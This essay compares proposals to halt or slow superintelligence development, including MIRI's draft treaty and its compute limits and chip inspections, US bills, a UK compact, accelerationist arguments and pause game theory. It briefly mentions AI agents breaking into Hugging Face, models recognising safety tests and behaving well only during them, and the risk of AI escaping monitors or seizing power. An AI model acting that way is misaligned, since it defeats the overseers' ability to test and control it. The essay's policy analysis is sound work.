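Anyone who expects the first superintelligence to be misaligned and to take power from humanity permanently has a simple reason to want development to stop before it is built. But people who share this worry disagree about what to stop and what should happen before development resumes.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI published in November 2025. It includes a full draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of as many countries as possible.

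Members would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence, which the treaty defines as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, so most of the treaty limits the steps leading to it. The main limit is on the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

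| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Up to 10²² FLOP** | No approval needed |
| **10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP** | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| **Above 10²⁴ FLOP** | Forbidden |
| **More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty** | Forbidden |

These limits are low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would have been illegal, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models but couldn't improve them much. MIRI would prefer to limit what AIs can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so MIRI proposes limiting training computation as a rough substitute.

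The limits would also become weaker as training methods improved. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after five years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. MIRI's treaty would therefore also forbid research on better methods for training the most capable general models, along with work that would help people evade inspection. MIRI acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but it argues, in part, that progress can come in sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given ability about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress at once. Developers of narrower systems, such as self-driving cars and medical tools, could get exemptions, even for runs above the main limit.

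### How inspectors would check

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) and bring it into a facility that inspectors can visit. It would then update its list of these clusters at least every 90 days. With 16 H100s, a developer would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so breaking the training limit while staying under the chip limit would be very slow.

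Larger hidden clusters are a bigger problem. MIRI thinks a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000, and expects fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. But 1,000 hidden chips could reach the forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, and 100 could do it in about four months. The treaty therefore relies heavily on whistleblowers, interviews and spies to find clusters that are too small to see from a satellite but large enough to reach that limit within months.

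Inspectors would have an easier job inside the declared facilities. They could install cameras, measure how much power the chips use, and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Slow cables between chips would let an owner run a finished model but not train one, because training requires much more traffic between chips. Chips that monitor themselves could replace many of the inspectors, but MIRI expects such chips to take two to five years to develop.

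Companies now use their models to do AI research, which undermines MIRI's assumption in August 2025 that running existing models wouldn't obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer. According to Faisal, OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September 2026 at about twice what it paid its human researchers, not counting shares. If a treaty froze AI at today's level, a company could secretly use its existing models to work on better training methods, in a facility where inspectors had confirmed no training was taking place. Inspectors would then need to know what people were asking the models to do. MIRI considers this much harder to verify and gave it as a reason to act early.

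### What would end the agreement

MIRI wants the treaty to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. It suggests several signs of this: years of success in alignment research, agreement among experts that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls against misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. MIRI thinks a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so it would authorise a long halt that leaders could cut short.

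Expert agreement is the hardest condition to meet, because experts would have to agree that the methods work on a system nobody is allowed to build. They could test the methods on weaker systems, but Carlsmith's point about dangerous inputs suggests that success there wouldn't settle how an AI would behave once it could take over. Somebody would therefore have to decide when incomplete evidence was good enough.

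The United States and China would make that decision, at least at first. They would be the original members of the treaty's governing council, which can change the rules only if all its members agree. The head of the treaty's technical body could tighten some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either country could therefore prolong the halt against the other's wishes or block a necessary tightening. The two could also agree to lift the halt against the wishes of everyone else.

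Yudkowsky and Soares call for a treaty of unlimited duration, which is less of a permanent ban than it sounds. Treaties often have no end date. The members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely in 1995, and North Korea later left it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope humanity will eventually build superintelligence, but only after enhancing human intelligence, so the end of their halt could depend as much on progress in biology or brain emulation as in AI safety. That could take much longer than the "years-long" record MIRI's draft calls for.

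### The Statement on Superintelligence

The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, but doesn't mention chips or inspectors. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the prohibition should stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in".

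A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the 2025 statement called for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one in the 2023 open letter, which asked AI companies to stop for at least six months. A six-month pause can end without anyone having learned anything, whereas the 2025 prohibition would continue until people had met a standard. Describing it simply as a ban hides the fact that it is conditional.

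The statement also leaves out who would judge whether scientists agree, how much agreement is enough, and whether "public" means one country's citizens or the whole world's. This vagueness probably helped it gain support, since people could sign it whether they expected scientists to agree within five years or never. Its signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from both left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The statement rules out lifting the prohibition before both conditions hold, but it doesn't commit anyone to lifting it once they do.

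### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Sanders introduced in September 2026 with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, does include a permanent ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their short summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing the US government.

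The definition based on human abilities covers far more than superintelligence in the usual sense. It includes AGI, which many people who fear superintelligence would welcome if it stayed under control. A permanent ban based on this definition would give up much more than a ban on AI that is far better than the best humans.

The bill goes further by banning "precursor" traits, according to the text cited in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). A precursor is any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and one that concerns getting round restrictions to hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including for use inside a company. People who broke the law could go to prison for up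 to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

The bill's separate pause on other advanced AI would last until a new federal department had written safety rules and begun reviewing models.

The bill is unlikely to pass soon, because Republicans control Congress and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Some employees of AI companies support it, though not necessarily as a permanent ban. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

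Casar has since suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. In an interview linked by Reason, he said the country couldn't let this continue unabated "until we have better control on the situation". A bill along those lines would be conditional, and Casar thinks it might attract some Republicans.

In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building and upgrading AI data centres. Under the bill text in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the moratorium would last until Congress passed AI legislation that expressly ended it. If Congress could never agree on such a law, the moratorium could last a very long time without anybody voting for a long one.

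### The Manchester Compact

The British government has the same worry but doesn't propose a halt. On 30 November 2026, Burnham warned that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree to a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. Under these guardrails, according to the Prime Minister's Office, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And the public should be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

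The compact contains no halt, but its guardrail about AI doing what people want would be extremely demanding if taken literally. The AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham, which Faisal quotes, warns that there is "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can ensure the safety of more capable systems. If developers had to satisfy the guardrail before building such systems, they would have to stop now, and the compact would be a conditional halt much like the one in the 2025 statement. If they only had to try to satisfy it, the compact might change very little. The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these may show which requirement the government has in mind.

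| Proposal | Kind of halt | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| **MIRI's draft agreement** | Conditional, possibly for decades | The United States and China together, at first |
| **Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty** | No fixed end | The countries that signed it |
| **Statement on Superintelligence** | Conditional | Unspecified |
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: superintelligence and precursors** | Permanent | A later Congress, by repealing it |
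| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: other advanced AI** | Temporary | The new federal department |
| **Casar's "skinny bill"** | Conditional | Not yet specified |
| **Data centre moratorium** | No fixed end | Congress, by passing a law that expressly ends it |
| **Manchester Compact** | None | Not applicable |

### What the public supports

In the Future of Life Institute's US poll, 64% felt that "superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven" safe, and only 5% supported "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", according to the poll summary quoted in a comment on the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025).

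The wording matters in both cases. "Until it is proven" sets a condition for ending the prohibition, so it appeals both to people who want a short delay and to people who doubt that proof will ever come. "Fast, unregulated development" is an unattractive description of the present, and anyone who wants even modest rules would probably reject it. At least 31% of people supported neither position. Some presumably had no opinion, but others may want regulation without a prohibition, which is roughly what Burnham proposes.

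It is also easy to agree that a company should prove its product safe when the question doesn't mention any drawbacks. Pollsters could test support better by asking whether people would still favor a halt if it delayed new medicines by ten years or if China might not join.

### Would rivals cheat?

The most common objection to a halt is that reckless developers would continue while careful ones stopped. MIRI largely accepts this objection to a halt by a single country. It estimated in 2025 that a halt by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by both the United States and China might gain a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up, unless the two countries made others stop too.

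This is a serious problem for the American bill, which would ban superintelligence at home immediately but only direct the government to seek agreements abroad. Its supporters could say that other countries are more likely to trust a government that has already restrained its own companies. But if talks failed, the United States would have given up its lead for a fairly short delay. The Manchester Compact has a similar weakness. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that it needs American and Chinese support.

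Some AI company leaders say they would pause or slow down if others did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the next month that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes both. These statements don't commit either man to anything now, because nobody can yet meet their condition. But if they are sincere, the main obstacle is a lack of trust, which reliable inspections could reduce.

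However, inspections would have to work extremely well. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and probably kept many countries from building nuclear weapons, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built them anyway. MIRI acknowledges in its draft that a single superintelligence outside the agreement could be as dangerous as a nuclear war. If five countries each had a 1% chance per year of secretly building one, the chance that none succeeded within 20 years would be only about 37% (0.99^100).

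MIRI's best answer is that very few countries can make the necessary chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies a machine essential for making them. The coalition could refuse to sell chips to countries that didn't join. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. That threat is credible against a small country but much less so against the United States or China, so the agreement depends mainly on those two countries continuing to want it.

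### Would enforcement be too intrusive?

How intrusive a halt would be depends on what inspectors have to look at. Governments already watch some industries closely. The US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities. Monitoring a few thousand large data centres this closely would be expensive for their owners, who would also worry about trade secrets, but would hardly affect anyone else.

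The limits on research are more troubling because they would make it illegal to work on certain ideas, and officials would question scientists to check that they weren't doing so. MIRI points out that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. But a nuclear secret isn't much use to someone without uranium or plutonium, whereas someone who learned a much better training method might need only chips that are already on sale. This makes the restriction more important to a halt and harder to enforce without watching a lot of people. The objection is stronger against a permanent halt than against one of 10 or 20 years, because over time it gets harder to avoid choosing between stopping technical progress and monitoring ordinary computers.

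### Would a ban catch useful AI?

Reason objects that the American bill would outlaw AI that companies already have. The best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, in which they wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", almost exactly one of the traits the bill prohibits. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations, which matters a lot when the test for a trait is only whether it "could lead to" superintelligence. Because the bill covers possession, even someone who downloaded a capable open model might be at risk.

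A supporter might answer that catching today's best models is intended, since AI that speeds up AI research is the most likely route to superintelligence. That is a reasonable argument for stopping such models now, but a much weaker one for banning them permanently, because the ability to speed up AI research might be harmless or even valuable once people know how to control the resulting systems.

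MIRI's limits on computing are clearer than rules against dangerous traits, because a developer knows before training whether a run will exceed 10²⁴ FLOP but may discover a dangerous trait only after the model exists. But counting FLOP is crude. A large model that only designs drugs would need an exemption, while a dangerous model trained with little computing would need only the approval of inspectors who couldn't be sure what it would do. MIRI also admits that its definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude things like spellcheckers. A better law might use computing to decide which projects need permission, and the finished model's traits to decide what people may do with it.

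### Testing instead of stopping

Some people who fear misaligned superintelligence would rather have outsiders test AI systems, with a pause only if a test finds something alarming. According to congress.wiki's summary, a 2025 US Senate bill would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI, with classified assessments by independent experts. The programme would recommend ways to contain dangerous systems and help Congress judge whether AI might reach superintelligence or escape human oversight. Developers and governments could also set safety thresholds in advance that would trigger a pause. For example, they could agree that a model able to copy itself to other computers must not go into use until its safeguards meet a certain standard.

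Whether testing is enough depends largely on how common dangerous systems are. Suppose testers catch nine out of ten dangerously misaligned models, and developers fix every one they catch. If each new generation of AI has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one dangerous model gets through in ten generations is about 10%. If each generation has an 80% chance of being dangerous, the chance rises to about 57%. Someone who thinks alignment usually works can therefore see tests as a strong safeguard, while someone who agrees with MIRI about alignment should see them as inadequate.

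The tests might also get worse as models learn to recognise them. And testers need the power to act on what they find. METR's staff could call Anthropic's risk report inadequate for ruling out misalignment, but they couldn't make the company stop.

Another option is a short pause in which early AGIs do most of the alignment research. MIRI considers this "an irresponsible gamble". AGIs weak enough to be fairly safe may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones might be misaligned themselves. People would have to trust the AGIs' work or find a way to get useful research from AIs they didn't trust. MIRI accepts that the plan might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now, but its main objection is that nobody should be confident it would. That is a good argument against relying on the plan, but not against trying it during a longer halt.

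People who prefer testing could still support much of what MIRI wants to do first. MIRI would introduce its agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and measures to build trust between countries, and the Manchester Compact also asks for openness and outside checks. But if a company wanted to train a much larger model, MIRI would forbid the training run, while people who prefer testing would allow it and examine the result.

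## Policies if never building it is the main worry, and rules that guard against both

People who fear that humanity will miss out on superintelligence may worry that it might never come, that it might come too late for people now alive, or that a rival country might build it first. These worries are easy to confuse, but they lead to different policies.

Someone who fears only that superintelligence will never be built should hardly mind a ten-year delay. If humanity could otherwise use the galaxies for a billion years, the delay would take up a hundred-millionth of that time. But someone who fears that superintelligence will come too late would mind a great deal, because about 600 million people would die during those ten years. Someone who fears a rival would mainly want to know whether the rival has stopped too.

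The fear that superintelligence will never be built is a weak reason to hurry. If there is a 0.2% chance each year that a permanent ban takes hold, building superintelligence five years sooner avoids about one percentage point of that risk. If the rush adds two percentage points to the risk of a takeover, and both outcomes are equally bad, hurrying does more harm than good. The fear does support opposing bans that have no way of ending. It doesn't support racing a rival, because superintelligence would be built whoever won.

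### The accelerationist case

Matthew Barnett's *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* is perhaps the strongest case by an advocate of speeding up AI, and it rests almost entirely on the harm of delay. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because, he says, nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime.

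At current death rates the figure is nearer 600 million, and AI might prevent only some of those deaths. In a population of eight billion, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. If AI could prevent every death as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would break even if it cut extinction risk by about 0.75 percentage points. If AI could prevent only a tenth of deaths, the delay would break even at 0.075 points, and Barnett's example of a bad trade would become a good one, losing 60 million lives to save an expected 80 million.

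Permanent loss plays little part in Barnett's argument. He doubts that anyone can predict a policy's effects over billions of years. He adds that AIs that killed everyone would presumably build their own civilisation, which makes their takeover a catastrophe "of replacement" rather than an astronomical one. Because he sets the far future aside, he can't count its loss against a ban either, so on his reasoning an 80-year halt is about as bad as a permanent one.

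His conclusion also depends on his belief that delay would do little to make AI safer. He argues that aircraft, lifts and anaesthetics became safe because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. That is true, but people could learn from a plane crash because it didn't kill everyone. Regulators also sometimes pause flights. After two crashes, they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX around the world in 2019, and American airlines couldn't fly it again until late 2020. One reader of the essay said that people find it harder to adapt when change is very fast. If safety comes from experience with each generation of AI, that seems a reason to spend longer with each one.

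Barnett favours a "presumption of liberty" because imposing caution on a whole society takes coercion. That is a fair objection to a badly run halt, but it is less persuasive when the people exercising the liberty are putting everyone else at risk.

### Hurry first, pause late

Bostrom also worries about superintelligence arriving too late, but his advice is more mixed. He recommends hurrying towards AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

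This is because he expects a late pause to add much more safety than an early one. In the scenario described earlier, the first 16 months after AGI becomes available cut the risk roughly in half. If the risk fell by 5% a year, about the pace he assumes for research before AGI, the same reduction would take about 13 years. So it can be best to speed up the years before AGI and reach the period of more productive safety research sooner, even for someone who then intends to pause. Häggström calls the paper accelerationist, which fairly describes its advice to speed up at first but not its advice to pause later.

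Bostrom chose these rates himself, and the quality of the advice depends on their accuracy. The late burst of progress would be smaller if the new system could recognise tests and behave well during them.

Bostrom's plan is also hard to time. In *Import AI 445*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that critics might compare it to catching a falling knife, where grabbing too early hurts and grabbing too late is useless. There will be no clear signal that AGI has arrived, and companies already use their models to build the next ones, so part of the deployment that Bostrom wants them to delay may happen inside the company before anyone agrees that AGI exists.

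### Who does the pausing

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause. In the first, the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. He finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement system and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. But he says the leader is only a few months ahead, so a 16-month pause would outlast the lead unless competitors agreed to stop too.

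OpenAI has tried something like this. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the company paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which laboratory was ahead.

The second kind is a moratorium imposed by one government, which can last longer than any company's lead. Bostrom thinks officials who adopt a moratorium for technical reasons are more likely to lift it than politicians who come to power through a movement that stigmatises superintelligence. The third kind, an international prohibition, can stop development from moving abroad, but for that reason it is the most likely to become permanent.

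He also describes a more limited agreement, in which the United States and China could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period if their projects were equally advanced as they came close to building dangerous systems. Both would let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle. This pause is the least likely of the international options to become permanent, and it could still give researchers time when they most needed it.

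### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several apply to weak pauses. Developers might move to less cooperative countries or work in secret. If the rules exempted national security, work might shift from companies to armies, with less public oversight and a greater danger of a coup. Countries that signed an agreement might cheat, or fight over accusations of cheating.

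A pause that is too effective creates other dangers. The system that enforces it could make the future more totalitarian, and a brief moratorium could become what he calls a "de facto permaban". A pause might also cause a recession, after which people would fight harder over what was left. Tightening a weak pause makes these dangers worse, so no design avoids every danger on the list.

A campaign can backfire without producing a pause. If nobody listens and no disaster follows, people may ignore the next warning. AI companies may unite against their critics and push out researchers who worry about safety, and some campaigners may become violent. A pause that comes too early could have a similar effect, because people would conclude that it had been pointless. This last danger seems smaller after the events of July 2026, which gave the public an obvious reason to stop.

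The list is a useful check on any proposal, but Bostrom gives no probabilities and no matching list for speeding up. He accepts that even a failed campaign could have good effects, such as more money for safety research. He also says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, because nobody directly controls when superintelligence arrives.

### Racing a rival

People who want their country to race usually assume that superintelligence is coming and that the winner will dominate everyone else. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in no country's interest, not even the likely winner's.

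They present the argument as a game between two countries and revise the payoffs in steps. Higher payoffs are better for the country that receives them.

| What happens | As advocates of racing see it | With the risks of a race | With doubts about the prize | With the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither country races** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| **Only this country races** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
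| **Both race** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Only the rival races** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At first the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). So both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

The first revision lowers the value of racing, because haste makes several disasters more likely. Misaligned AI could take over, even a country that solved alignment could misuse its AI, and a rival that expected to lose the race might start a war. AI could also help an attacker find nuclear submarines and missiles, so nuclear powers might keep their weapons ready to launch on shorter notice. If racing doubled the pace of development, researchers would have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next.

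The second revision lowers the value of winning. A small lead might not be enough for domination, and rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage its data centre. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the lead could grow, but the chance that no government controlled the result would also grow.

These two revisions don't yet make restraint the better choice. In the third column of numbers, racing does as well as restraint if the rival holds back (3 each) and better if the rival races (1 against 0). The argument needs the last revision, in which cooperation raises the value of mutual restraint to 5. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating, but only if the other does too. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, restraint is worth 5q and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so restraint is better when q is above one third. Dung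 and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so the one third isn't a literal estimate. But the calculation shows why inspections matter so much, since they give each side a reason to believe the other has stopped.

They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, and they think such certainty is unrealistic. In July 2025 they wrote that no real race to AGI had begun, citing low government investment and the free movement of talent between countries. A year later, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies wrote in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives the statement's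 full text and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The statement is evidence that the stag hunt reasonably describes at least some of the companies, because it comes from people who feel trapped in a race and are asking for a way out.

Countries could also deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about this. Deterrence might delay superintelligence, but better training methods would eventually make the large, easily attacked data centres unnecessary. If cyberattacks stopped working, missiles would be the only means of sabotage left. Deterrence is also a poor policy for anyone who fears that superintelligence will never be built, because it leaves open when building would become acceptable.

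### A slowdown with an end

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the most ambitious attempt to address both worries. It recommends a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and use the time to solve alignment. The plan calls for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries continue to scale up slowly (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid jobs by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

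Such a world would get many of AI's benefits well before superintelligence, so people would lose less from the delay than from a complete halt. The plan depends on a deal that the two governments haven't made. If they made one, they would need rules to keep it from ending too soon or lasting forever, and several kinds are available.

### Conditions for resuming

Anthropic says a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Stated conditions reduce the danger of a permanent halt, because opponents of the pause can hold the government to them. They also reduce the danger of a premature launch, because a government under pressure can't end the pause just by announcing that the problem has gone away.

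Conditions can fail by being too strict. An OpenAI employee who signs as @viemccoy supported "Pacing the Frontier" but promised to fight a permanent pause and a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". The worry is reasonable, since nobody could meet a condition that required proof that a superintelligence will be safe in every situation. Conditions can also be too vague to apply. The New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter in which state lawmakers ask AI companies to pace themselves until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable systems. But safety and capability have no common unit, so people could argue indefinitely about which was ahead.

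Numerical conditions are clearer but can test only what people can safely repeat. To be 95% confident that a monitoring system misses fewer than 1% of attempted escapes, testers need about 300 staged attempts without a miss. But they can't give an AI 300 real chances to take over the world, so someone has to judge how far the staged results carry over, and incentives can bias that judgment. An official who approves a disastrous launch will be blamed, but one who refuses a safe launch may escape blame even if millions of people die waiting. A company's own staff would be biased towards launching. Requiring the official to publish regular estimates of both the risk of launching and the harm from waiting would partly remedy this, because the official would have to justify refusals too.

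### Expiry dates

A ban with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it, whereas an open-ended ban lasts until a government decides to resume, and there will always be reasons to put that off. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer on the edge of cold water who keeps deciding to go in a little later. He adds that it could happen even without weakness of will, because if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but a single international body with broad discretion would face no competitor.

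If the halt expires unless governments renew it, they have to justify it again each time. How long it lasts then depends heavily on how easily they renew it.

| Chance of each renewal | Halt lasts at least 20 years | Halt lasts at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| **80%** | 51% | 1.4% |
| **95%** | 86% | 38% |

If safety research needs 20 years, a permanent halt is almost impossible under the first row, but the halt has nearly a 50% chance of ending too soon. Under the second row, researchers have a good chance of finishing, but there is also a fair chance that the halt lasts a century. Renewal could also become a formality. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades.

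A known end date also makes stockpiling chips during a halt more dangerous, because companies could prepare training runs to start as soon as the halt ended, and each country would suspect the others of starting early. Governments could combine end dates with conditions, allowing renewal only if an independent assessor found that a stated safety condition was still unmet. A dishonest or timid assessor could still defeat that rule, but would have to do so in public every five years.

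### Safety research during the halt

Paying for safety research during a halt reduces the risk of takeover and makes a permanent halt less likely, because researchers may eventually meet the conditions for ending it. A halt without such research could leave humanity facing the same decision 20 years later with little new evidence.

Safety work might stall without stronger AI models to study, as Bostrom's model implies, but existing ones can still help. Mowshowitz quotes a supporter of pacing who once thought a delay pointless but was "shocked" by how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment researchers. If current models have made researchers much faster, they could do a lot of useful work in even six months without new ones. *A short summary of AI 2040* describes a treaty designed to slow the race while keeping research on alignment and control moving.

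Such an exemption is also easy to abuse. Work on making models follow instructions can make them more useful and profitable, and a company could call almost any experiment safety research. But if inspectors refused every doubtful project, they would slow the research that the halt was supposed to allow.

### Limits on enforcement powers

Limiting officials' powers reduces the danger that they will prolong a halt to keep their jobs and influence. A law could let inspectors check large computing centres but not private conversations, cancel all their powers on the day the halt ends, and let a different body decide whether to extend the halt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recommend inspection methods that reveal as little as possible beyond whether a country is complying, which would also protect trade secrets.

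The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) rejects a pause altogether. It argues that complying governments couldn't force a pause on a powerful country that refused, and that a working pause would involve "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide. The first objection is strong against a halt that the United States or China doesn't join. The second applies mainly to a long halt, because inspectors would have to check smaller machines as training got cheaper.

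Strict limits on inspectors also limit how long a halt can work. Once people could train dangerous AI on ordinary computers, a government would have to break its promise to limit surveillance or let the halt fail. This time limit is a useful safeguard for someone who fears that superintelligence will never be built, but a serious defect for someone who thinks alignment will take a century.

### Medicine that doesn't need superintelligence

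Medical progress makes a delay less harmful without shortening it. In Bostrom's example, medicine cuts age-related decline by 90% within five years. If people's yearly risk of death fell by the same proportion, a 50-year wait would mean five years at today's risk and 45 years at a tenth of it. That is about the same total risk as 9.5 years at today's level.

Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long trials and then reach billions of people. A reply under Barnett's essay, apparently his own, argues that better medical AI wouldn't be enough to reverse ageing or cure cancer. More medical research in 1925 wouldn't have given hospitals MRI scanners, because those also needed other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium. This is a good reason to expect slow progress from medical AI alone, though far more of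 the necessary industry exists in 2026 than existed in 1925.

If research on ageing succeeded, it could make a permanent halt more likely, since people who expected to live for centuries would have less reason to risk ending the halt. Longer lives would also help dictators, because old age could no longer be relied on to end their rule. A government that funded this research would therefore have more reason to set an end date for any halt and for the powers used to enforce it.
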